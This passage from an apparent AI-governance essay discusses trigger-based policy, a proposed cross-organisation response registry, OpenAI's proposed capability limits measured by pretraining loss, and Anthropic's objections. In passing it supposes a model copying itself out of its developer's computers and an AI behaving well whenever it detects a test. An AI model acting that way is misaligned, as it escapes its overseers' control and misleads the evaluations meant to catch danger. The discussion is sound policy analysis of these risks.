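Mengesha argues that the frameworks work inside one company but adapt poorly when several organisations have to respond together. Suppose a model copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself. The developer, cloud providers, power companies and governments might all need to act, but no framework specifies who does what. They would first discuss this during the crisis, or act without knowing one another's plans. The officials in RAND's European exercises had a similar problem when they tried to decide whether they faced a national crisis.

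Anthropic's framework did include a condition that depended on its competitors, but it allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another company passed a capability threshold without them. This is understandable for a company that doubts its restraint would make the world safer if others carried on. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could release all the others from their commitments.

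Companies also have little reason to fix the problem themselves. A company that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage, while everyone benefits from a safer industry. Vague commitments leave companies more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations in which people stopped investing enough to avoid a disaster once they were unsure where the threshold was. AI companies face the same uncertainty, since nobody knows which capability level is dangerous.

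Mengesha proposes a public registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would use. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, such as a hospital network planning to move its systems to a cloud provider that plans to shut down. Organisations could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was reached.

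Nobody has tried this, and companies would have an incentive to file plans vague enough to permit anything. Before a company forfeits a bond, somebody also has to rule that a trigger has been reached, which will be difficult if the measurement is as uncertain as METR's was for Opus 4.6. Comparing plans is more promising than enforcing them, because people can spot a conflict between two plans by reading them, before anything has gone wrong.

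### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase. This is an adaptive pathway with the burden of proof reversed, because development would stop at each limit unless companies showed that it was safe to continue.

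The proposal needs a signpost that every company can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

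*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought this was much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Loss would reflect at least some of those efficiency gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's loss figures and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives some of the figures, along with scores on an index of overall capability.

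| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model's loss may fall below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Companies could also game the measure by rearranging training or changing the format of the test. And each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures are falling but not the figures themselves. A common limit of 0.89 would therefore mean something different at each company.

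Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The Environment Agency doesn't have this problem, because installing a tide gauge doesn't affect the sea.

These objections are strong against loss used alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan also wants several, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all of them at once, but somebody has to decide what to do when they disagree. If three independent signposts each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, acting on any one of them gives a 27% chance of acting needlessly that year, while waiting for all three gives only a 51% chance of acting in time.

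AI companies may hold the most relevant measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much its AI R&D was accelerating, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could help competitors. It now plans to give several outside evaluators continuing access, which would help if they can tell a government that a trigger has been reached without revealing the confidential evidence.

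### When there is no good trigger

Some dangers arrive without a usable warning. If an AI system behaves well whenever it detects a test, the signpost reading will stay low until it is too late. Progress can also come in jumps. The longest horizon METR had measured rose from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. At today's average rate, that increase would have taken four and a half months. A government can add a margin for jumps of that size, but not for one that covers all five doublings at once.

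Some responses are too slow for a trigger to work. If the inspection system took 36 months to set up, the trigger would be at about nine minutes, a level that models passed before METR published its first measurements in March 2025. The government should then either start at once or find a faster response. Shortening the response from 18 months to six would move the trigger from 5 hours to 50 hours, which would probably help more than any improvement in forecasting.

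The method also fails if the first step closes off the others. Publishing a powerful model's weights is one such step, and waiting can be another. If a government waits while companies build more data centres than inspectors can keep up with, it loses the option of effective inspection without having decided to give it up.

Finally, the people in charge may not act. American officials went ahead with bombing North Vietnam despite a warning. A trigger agreed in advance makes inaction more visible, but a government can still say that the measurement is faulty or that circumstances have changed, and sometimes it will be right. In the Colorado River simulations, the next project started automatically, but real states argue about who should pay. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest preparing actions for moments when support is high, such as a drought. A serious AI incident might create such a moment,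 and a government with a draft law ready could try to pass it then.

### Finding signposts in a story

A detailed scenario can help planners choose what to watch. They can start with an event they want to prevent, go back in the story by their lead time, and ask what somebody could have measured at that point.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so a response that takes 18 months would have to start by June 2026. AI has not yet taken over coding at the leading company by then, and a planner who waited for that would be too late. But in the story, AI has been making software progress 1.5 times as fast since early 2026. That speed-up would be a better signpost, provided that companies reported it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that the company has already passed 1.5, though the low end of the range that Lifland and colleagues quote is below that.

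For this use, the order of events in the story matters much more than the dates, which need not be accurate. If the events happened in the same order but took twice as long, the speed-up would still come before automated coding, and the planner would have more time. But if AI could take over coding without first speeding up research, the signpost would give no warning.

A second scenario helps planners find signposts that distinguish between two futures, as in Scoblic and Tetlock's proposal. Rising revenue at AI companies, for example, would fit both a world heading for superintelligence and one in which AI becomes an ordinary, profitable technology, so a planner who has written out both scenarios can rule it out as a signpost.
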